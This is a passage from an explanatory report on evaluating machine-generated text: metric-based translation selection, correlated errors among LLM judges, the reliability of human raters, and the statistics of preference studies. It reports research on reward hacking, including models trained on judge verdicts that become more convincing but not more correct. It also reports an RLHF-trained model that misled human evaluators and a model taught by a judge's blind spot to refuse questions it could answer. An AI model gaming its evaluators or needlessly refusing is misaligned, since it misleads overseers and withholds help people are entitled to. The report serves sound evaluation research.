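Evaluating translations with a different metric from the one used to select them did not solve the problem. Selection with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese→English, raters scored the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones, even though other learned metrics scored them significantly better. Raters also scored translations selected by MetricX-QE, which doesn't use references, worse than the greedy ones, while six other learned metrics scored them higher.

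The best ensemble combined the metrics that Google could use commercially, both learned metrics and word-overlap ones. It beat greedy decoding significantly overall (p < 0.001) and was the best system in five of the six language pairs. Average error scores by type of text are available for two of the pairs:

| Text | Greedy | MetricX | COMET-22 | MetricX and MetricX-QE | Broad ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
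| Into German: news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| Into German: user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Into German: social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Into German: speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| Into English: news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Into English: user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Into English: manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

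The broad ensemble beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text. The combination of MetricX and MetricX-QE did so on only two, as one would expect if closely related metrics make similar errors. The comparison is imperfect because that combination used one metric to shorten the list and the other to choose from it, and many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

Kovacs and colleagues think that choosing translations with a single metric often makes them more fluent but less accurate. In the Chinese reviews, choosing with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. With the broad ensemble, the fluency error score was 0.34 and the accuracy error score was 1.35. One review says that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a smooth translation saying the item was out of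 stock, but COMET-22 and CometKiwi scored it below the greedy translation.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR with a single metric to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older models had more room to improve in fluency, so those gains outweighed the errors. The Japanese results fit this explanation, because the smaller models gained 10 to 23 points from selection and the two largest gained 5 or 6. But each passage in the Google study had only one rater, so the size of the ensemble's advantage is uncertain.

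An ensemble of metrics can fail if most of them are similar to the metric used to optimize the system, as happened with AutoRank and Shy in 2025.

### How much a panel adds

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with each other, the error of their average score has variance

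σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.5, it can never fall below half of σ². Another way to express this is that the panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive.

The effect on selection follows from the earlier model, in which a score is quality plus error. Suppose again that quality and each judge's error have variance 1, and that a panel's average score picks the best of 100 drafts:

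| Panel | Winner's expected quality | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| 100 judges, correlation 0.5 | 2.04 | 1.03 |

Five independent judges do much better than 100 correlated ones.

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds a point to long answers, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can separate quality from a shared error.

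In one of their tests, five reward models and judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average and made the chosen answer's score less inflated. None of the more elaborate weighting rules was clearly better than a plain average. The panel still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while a perfect selector would have done so for 37%.

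Measured correlations between LLM judges are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The study used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with 100 human answers per item. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while the corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8. On the first dataset, all nine judges contradicted the human majority on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

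| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

This comparison is somewhat harsh on the panel, because nobody can tell which judge is best without human answers to check against, and the best judge wasn't the same every time. When an evaluator has no such answers, a panel still protects against picking a poor judge.

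Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that stronger judges can share even more of their errors. The judges picked which of two responses was better in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and in a safety dataset. The table's correlation and worth figures are for RewardBench.

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority correct: RewardBench | Majority correct: safety |
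|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Using judges from different companies did not make their errors much more independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers, 0.40 for Gemini models, and only 0.07 for a frontier model paired with a small open one. Adding small models to the frontier ones therefore brought in new information and produced the best majority vote on the safety data, but on RewardBench the three frontier models did better alone. Judges also need to be accurate, since one that guessed at random would make independent errors too.

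Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. When ten judges each compare two systems on 100 items, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating the votes as separate produced a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

Several experiments from 2026 tested panels and stronger judges under harder conditions, either by using them to train a model or by testing them on answers from a model trained this way. The questions had known answers, so the experiments measured correctness, not reader preference. With an answer key, researchers can tell a better answer from one that is only more convincing.

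Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The format left it little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the model as judge accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Other judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers:

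| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Requiring the three families to agree lowered the error rate, but the panel still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Training directly on the panel's verdict did not solve the problem either. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's pass rate no longer diverged from accuracy.

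The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy depended on how many wrong answers the model produced. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When a model could write out its reasoning and was right 84% of the time, the gap after training was 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment.

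Changing the procedure helped more than using a larger judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's answer, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recalculate. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This method suits questions with one right answer. Two good translations or stories can differ in almost every word, so a judge can't assess the model's version by checking whether it matches its own.

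In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the damage depends on the judge's own ability or on how far it exceeds that of the model being trained. Across 12 combinations of small models and judges, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, although the judges accepted more answers in every case where Wang recorded acceptance. The next table gives results for a model with half a billion parameters that was right 33% of the time at the start. The AUC measures how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones before training. The column after it gives the rise in wrong answers accepted, as a share of the largest possible rise.

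| Judge | AUC | Rise in wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |

Better judges limited the damage, but training with even the best one did not help the model solve more problems. The judge may not be the cause, since training this model on the answer key produced no clear gain either. A larger model improved by 5.4 points with the answer key but showed no detectable improvement with any judge.

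Across all 12 combinations, the judge's AUC correlated with the depth of the damage at −0.69, compared with −0.30 for the gap between judge and model. The speed results also count against the gap as the main cause. One judge led its model by more than another judge did, but reached the same level of wrongly accepted answers after about 26 steps instead of 90. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The results from the 7B and 8B judges also show that size alone is a poor guide when judges come from different families.

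### Which errors spread to new questions

A judge's mistake on one training question matters less if the model doesn't repeat it elsewhere. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. In 814 training runs, judges' mistakes about single answers mostly didn't carry over to other questions. The judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only three points more often on new ones.

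Errors about a whole kind of question did spread. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before. When the researchers blocked the refusal, it usually still gave the right capital. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate were no different from those of models trained with the same number of random rejections, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual summary figures.

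A majority vote of five judges did not help because the judges doubted the same answers. Models trained on their vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such refusals because it didn't have the blind spot.

The researchers also tried a method that doesn't need the answer key. They sampled 32 answers from each model before training, then rewarded it for giving the majority answer, or for declining when fewer than 20 samples agreed. On new questions, models trained this way scored only 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained on the answer key, and they declined to answer roughly a tenth of the questions about capitals. The method gave worse results for one model on one dataset, where the model was often confidently wrong.

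The result most relevant to writing may be that when a judge rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A preference for length or formatting can spread this way because, unlike a mistaken fact, it doesn't depend on the question. Training can reinforce a feature only if the model produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, could usually predict which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced the feature by how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

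### Testing for independent errors

These experiments support all three remedies, provided the new evaluator is accurate and its errors differ from those the system learned to exploit. A different metric can meet this condition if it uses other evidence, such as an answer key. A panel meets it to the extent that its members make mistakes on different texts. A stronger judge meets it if it no longer makes the errors the system exploits, which higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

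The condition is easier to check in maths than in writing. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one tended to favour what the other marked down. Human ratings are needed to tell which judge to believe.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. For a system trained on a metric, those examples need to include output it produced after training. Zhou's three-family panel accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 9 points more often afterward. Checking the panel only on the earlier answers would therefore have overstated its reliability after training.

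## How should human preference studies be run and read?

Human ratings can settle a disagreement with an automatic metric only if the ratings are reliable. When a metric shows an improvement and raters see none, the raters may be wrong. They may lack the skill or time to notice what changed, or the study may have too few comparisons to detect it.

### How much raters agree

In 12 language pairs of the 2025 translation competition, every rater scored the same set of control translations, which allows a direct check on the raters. Kocmi and colleagues measured how well the raters' scores correlated. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest average human scores among the systems for each language pair.

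| English into | Raters | Correlation between raters | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9–78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7–94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5–87.5 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8–89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5–88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5–9.8 |

Agreement between raters depends partly on how much the translations vary in quality, so the higher agreement in Arabic than in Japanese doesn't show that the Arabic raters were excellent or the Japanese ones careless. Raters agree easily when some translations are in the wrong variety of Arabic and others are good. They agree less when all the translations are decent, or when nearly all are unusable, as in Maasai. The variation in quality doesn't explain everything, though. The two Ukrainian raters' scores correlated at 0.64, although the systems' averages ranged only from 79.8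 to 90.3.

Even when raters agree little on single passages, their average ratings can rank systems fairly accurately. Each system received about 380 ratings. If the random errors in those ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of about 1 point. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all raters share. The Serbian raters had a respectable correlation of 0.57, yet their official annotations left nonexistent words unmarked.

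*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small LLM judges with nine human annotators, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. When annotators agree this closely, noise in their ratings can't explain a large gap between their scores and a judge's.

### Experts and crowd workers

The choice of raters can change a study's result. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-rate ten translations of the English→German test set from the 2020 competition. One group scored them from 0 to 6, as crowd workers also did, and another marked errors using MQM, where lower scores are better. Human-P in the table is a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible.

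| Translation | Official 2020 rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Online-A (machine) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. The official evaluation had ranked Human-P last, and the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. The crowd workers' average scores for the ten translations spanned only 0.46 points of the scale, while the professionals' spanned 1.84.

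The official and professional ratings differed in more than rater skill. Researchers and translators did the official English→German ratings, while crowd workers did the Chinese→English ones by comparing each translation with a reference instead of the source. The two columns that use the 0–6 scale are the fairest comparison of crowd workers with professionals, although the professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd workers once.

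Almost all the automatic metrics agreed better with the professionals' MQM ranking of the machine systems than the official human ratings did. This is the best evidence that a metric can be more reliable than untrained or hurried raters. But the metrics were good only at ranking machines. Their average Kendall's tau with the MQM ranking was 0.64 for English→German and 0.44 for Chinese→English, and it fell to 0.12 and 0.16 when Freitag and colleagues included human translations. Comparing a model with professional translators in 2020 would have needed professional raters, because the metrics and the crowd both underrated the professional translations.

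### Texts that hide their errors

Raters can also miss errors because of how a text is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers marked errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group gave the same texts an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

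The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked 300 of the outputs for each type of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score, so a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to reward a confident tone.

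In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The reward model was based either on people's judgments of such arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

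Training increased the share of answers people accepted by 9.4 percentage points with the arena-based reward and 6.0 points with the other reward, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the arena-based reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other. After training with the other reward, people's verdicts were worse than chance, with 58.5% of them wrong.

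These figures probably overstate the danger for careful readers. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long and took roughly 15 minutes to read, so people who had three minutes relied heavily on the model's argument. A second experiment, on programming, based the reward on only the two simplest tests of each program, which encourages programs that work only in simple cases. The study is still a warning that a metric-trained system can win a preference study for the same reason it wins on the metric. Collecting fresh human ratings doesn't help if the raters make the mistakes the system has learned to exploit.

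### When to trust the metric and when to trust preference

A metric deserves more trust than raters when the text has a quality that can be checked, the raters can't check it in the time they have, and the metric was built from the work of people who could. The system also must not have been optimised for that metric. Translation accuracy can meet these conditions, as in the 2020 competition.

LLM judges can match crowd workers on some of these tasks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared how models and people mark passages in texts, such as errors. Models and people agreed only moderately overall, but where the annotators were crowd workers, the strongest models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Even workers who had passed a qualifying test made about as many errors as the models.

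The goal of a birthday greeting or a short story is usually for readers to like it. If most intended readers prefer one version after reading both in full, no expert standard makes them wrong, although a publisher may also care whether the story is original. Disagreement between readers is then useful information about their tastes. Raters can also disagree without either being wrong when they have a written criterion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many criteria have several valid interpretations, which a single "correct" label per text hides. For example, two raters applying the same rule about tone might disagree about a greeting to a manager because one finds it too informal and the other finds it friendly.

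Many texts need both preference ratings from readers and accuracy checks by experts. Readers can say which version of a manual they find easier to follow, but someone who knows the machine has to check whether the instructions are right.

### How many comparisons a study needs

Suppose readers would choose the new system 55% of the time if they could compare every text it will ever write. A study that tests this against 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about

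n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

independent comparisons, where p is the true win rate. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For p = 0.55 the result is about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about ten points either way. A study this small would detect a true win rate of 55% only 17% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the improvement, because only an observed win rate of about 60% or more would be significant.

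The comparisons also have to be independent, which several votes on the same pair of texts are not. The formula for panels of LLM judges also applies to human readers. If five readers judge each of 100 pairs and their votes on a pair correlate at 0.3, the 500 votes give about as much information as 227 independent ones. Adding readers for the same 100 pairs could never raise that above 333, so beyond a certain point it's better to add new texts.

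Freitag and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for translation. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings per system, rankings were more accurate when raters saw three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they saw longer stretches of fewer documents. They needed 951 MQM ratings per system for English→German and 3,720 for Chinese→English to reach an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the full-data ranking. The professional raters also differed in strictness. One German rater's error scores were 23% above average and another's were 15% below, so it helps to have the same person rate both systems' versions of a passage.

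### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

In 2018, researchers claimed that their Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) explains that the claim was based on finding no significant difference between ratings of the system's translations and ratings of professional ones. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw each sentence without the surrounding text, so they couldn't notice errors that only context would reveal. Choices like these make a study more likely to miss a real difference.

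A small sample can hide a real preference. If a new system wins 52 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate is about 42% to 62%. The result is not significant, but readers could still clearly prefer either system.

To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers must first decide how large a difference they would still consider unimportant. Suppose they count a true win rate between 45% and 55% as equal. In an equivalence test, they then have to reject both the hypothesis that the true rate is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher, each with a one-sided 5% test. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

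Two systems can be considered practically equal if the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely between 45% and 55%. With 100 comparisons, the interval extends about 8 points either way, so it can't fit within those limits even if the result is exactly 50–50. For an 80% chance of showing practical equality, a study needs about 860 comparisons if the systems are truly equal and about 1,010 if the true win rate is 51%. That is at least as many as it needs to show that one system wins 55% of the time.

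A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 10,000 comparisons, a win rate of 51.5% is significantly above 50%, but its 90% interval, 50.7% to 52.3%, is well inside the limits for an unimportant difference.

Often only one of the limits matters. A company that could save money by switching to a model may only need to know that readers don't like the model's texts much less than the current ones. A non-inferiority test checks just the lower limit, so a model that readers strongly prefer also passes.

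### Can an LLM judge replace the raters?

Studies of this size are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer human labels. One approach is to test whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that annotator or the LLM is closer to the rest. Suppose three people score a story 4, 4 and 2, and the LLM gives it 4. When the test leaves out the third person, the LLM matches the other two and the third person is two points away, so the LLM wins. When it leaves out the first person, the remaining scores are 4 and 2, so the LLM and the first person are equally close to them, and the tie counts for both.

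For each annotator, the test calculates the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the LLM. It then checks whether

LLM's share > annotator's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human work. If the shares are 80% and 85% and ε is 10 points, the question is whether 80% is significantly above 75%. After a correction for running several tests, the LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

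On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one of four prompting techniques. This count is lenient because, with up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may pass partly by luck. A team that picks a judge this way should retest the chosen combination on new items.

The procedure requires the same annotators to label every item, which often doesn't happen when many people contribute a few labels each. When different annotators label different items, it may be impossible to tell whether a judge's agreement depends on the annotator or on the items. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of 102 claims and with another on 94.1% of a different 101 claims. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the first annotator might have been less accurate or had harder claims. At the start, both annotators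 had labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such sparse labels. Each item needs at least three human labels, but different people can label different items. The procedure draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each and measures their overall agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It then replaces one label per item with the LLM's and measures agreement again. It repeats these steps many times with new samples.

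The LLM passes if its label increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least about 95% of the samples. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the LLM must raise it by less than 0.04. This is a non-inferiority test. Under an equivalence test, an LLM could fail for agreeing with people better than they agreed with each other.

About 100 items were often enough. In experiments with 18 LLMs and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Whether an LLM passed depended mainly on the task. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) proposes another method for sparse labels, which considers both the order and size of the scores.

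Neither annotator test can detect errors that the LLM shares with the annotators. If confident writing misleads both the annotators and the LLM judge, the judge will still pass. The tests also average over items, so a judge can pass despite a bias towards one system. Suppose readers prefer each system in 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 90. If all ten errors favour the metric-trained system, the judge gives that system a win rate of 60%.

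High overall agreement can hide failures on the items that matter most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) looked for doubtful items in BLiMP, a test of whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. A panel of LLMs was right about 94.9% of the items and a single person about 86.9%. But only 5.5% of the items were doubtful, and the panel found 11% of those while the person found 47%. None of the seven LLM validators did better than one human judge on a measure that balances missed items against false alarms. For this reason, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement in its guidance on LLM judges, according to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026).

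### Using automatic scores to save human labels

A safer approach is to keep human raters but use automatic scores to make their ratings go further. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. People rate both systems' versions of a random sample of texts, while a metric scores those and many more. The estimated human lead of one system over the other is

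λ × (average metric lead on unrated texts) + average of (human lead − λ × metric lead) on rated texts

where λ is a number that controls how much the metric contributes.

For example, a model might lead an expert workflow by 6.0 metric points on 2,000 unrated passages, and by 6.5 metric points but only 1.0 human point on 200 rated passages. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6.0 + (1.0 − 6.5) = 0.5 points. The metric's two leads nearly cancel, which leaves a correction that lowers the human lead by 0.5 points because the rated passages happened to suit the model slightly better than the others did.

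For any fixed λ the estimate is correct on average, even if the metric greatly overrates one of the systems, provided the rated passages are a random sample and the human ratings measure the right thing. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When unrated texts greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly

r²

where r is the correlation between the human lead and the metric lead on single texts. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.7 saves 49%. Even a negative correlation helps, because the method can use a metric that is reliably wrong.

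The formula also implies that savings may be small for systems trained on the metric. Optimisation tends to lower the metric's correlation with human ratings among high-scoring texts, and the saving falls with the square of that correlation. The evaluation is still valid but costs nearly as much as one without the metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six datasets from the translation competitions. Having people rate both systems on the same passages was generally more efficient than using different passages for each.

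*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends that researchers label a random sample of items, with 15 labels as the bare minimum. They should adjust the judge's prompt only on other items, because even rewording it after looking at the judge's disagreements with people makes the judge seem more accurate on those items than it is. If the judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, is below about 0.41, the judge isn't worth using.

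A metric made for the task might save more labels. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than 100 human labels to combine existing metrics with newly written LLM-judge criteria. With the stronger of two LLMs, the combined metric agreed with people better than an ordinary LLM judge on all five tasks, including product descriptions and travel plans, but its Kendall's tau was only 0.15 to 0.38. That may be enough to save some labels, but not to replace the raters. The labels used to build the metric can't also be used to correct it.

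### How large a metric lead has to be

Human ratings can also show how well a given lead on a metric predicts human preference. Researchers sort pairs of texts by the difference in their metric scores and record how often people prefer the higher-scoring text.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AutoDesign* using academic posters, which depend on layout as well as text. A coding agent repeatedly revised the software that guides a model to turn a research paper into a poster, and kept the revisions that raised an automatic score. The team then compared posters using PosterBench, a separate 100-point score covering the same seven qualities as the first, including faithfulness to the paper, readability and appearance.

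Raters who didn't know which system had made each poster gave 933 valid judgments. When the scores were at least 20 points apart, they preferred the higher-scoring poster 74.4% of the time, so even a lead that large didn't guarantee a preference.

AutoDesign averaged 78.32 on PosterBench, 7.45 points ahead of the commercial system Claude Design. That lead can't be converted directly into a win rate, because it averages over posters with large leads, small leads and deficits. In the direct human comparison, which is better evidence of preference, AutoDesign had the highest estimated preference rate of the systems in the study, 64.0%, with an interval of 55.2% to 77.8%. Raters did favour the optimised system, although the size of its advantage is uncertain.

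A calibration of this kind, like the conversion tables for translation metrics, may not hold for a newly optimised system. Developers can check whether it holds only by including that system's output in the pairs that people judge.

### A worked design

The company in the earlier example has to choose between its translators' workflow and a model tuned on a translation metric. The model is cheaper, so the company decides before the study to accept a true win rate as low as 45%, provided the model doesn't make noticeably more serious errors.

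The engineers finish tuning and freeze the model, including its method for choosing among drafts. The company then draws 400 passages at random from manuals that neither the engineers nor the translators have worked on. Both systems translate every passage under their normal conditions, and nobody may revise the results. A clerk puts the two versions in the same page layout but doesn't shorten either one, since length is part of what readers will get.

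The company hires 24 professional translators who know the subject and did not work on either system. Each translator judges 50 pairs, and every passage gets three judgments. They see the source and its context, with the two translations unlabelled and in random order, and choose the better one or a tie. The company does not set a short time limit.

A pilot study on other passages found that judgments of the same pair correlated at 0.2. The 1,200 judgments therefore give about as much information as 857 independent ones, and the margin of error is 3.3 points. If the systems are equally good, the study has an 83% chance of showing that the model's win rate is above 45%. Differences in taste between translators would widen the margin. If the model's win rate varied between translators with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be 3.9 points with 24 translators and 5.2 with six.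 The analysis should estimate this variation from the data.

Raters could prefer a fluent translation even if it gives the wrong voltage, so technicians who read both languages separately check all 800 translations for serious errors against the source and the machine's specifications. The model fails if the 90% interval for the difference in serious error rates, the model's minus the other system's, extends to 3 percentage points or higher. If both systems make serious errors in 3% of passages, the model has about an 80% chance of passing.

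The company writes down its rule before anyone sees a judgment. These are the decisions for four possible win rates, with ties counted as half and 95% intervals that assume translators with similar tastes:

| Model's win rate | Interval | Decision if the model passes the error check |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.7–58.3% | Translators prefer the model, so use it |
| 49% | 45.7–52.3% | The model is not much worse, so use it because it is cheaper |
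| 47% | 43.7–50.3% | Undecided, so keep the workflow or run a larger study |
| 42% | 38.7–45.3% | Translators prefer the workflow, so keep it |

If the model fails the error check, the company keeps the workflow regardless of the win rate. It analyses the results only once, after collecting all the judgments, because stopping as soon as the numbers look favourable would make a lucky result more likely.

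The company could also have an LLM judge compare 4,000 more passages and combine its verdicts with the translators' using prediction-powered evaluation. If the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.4 with the translators' average verdicts, the margin of error would shrink from about 3.3 points to 3.1. The rule would have to specify this method, the judge and its prompt in advance. If the engineers later tune the model again, the company needs new passages and new judgments, because these results apply only to the version the translators saw.
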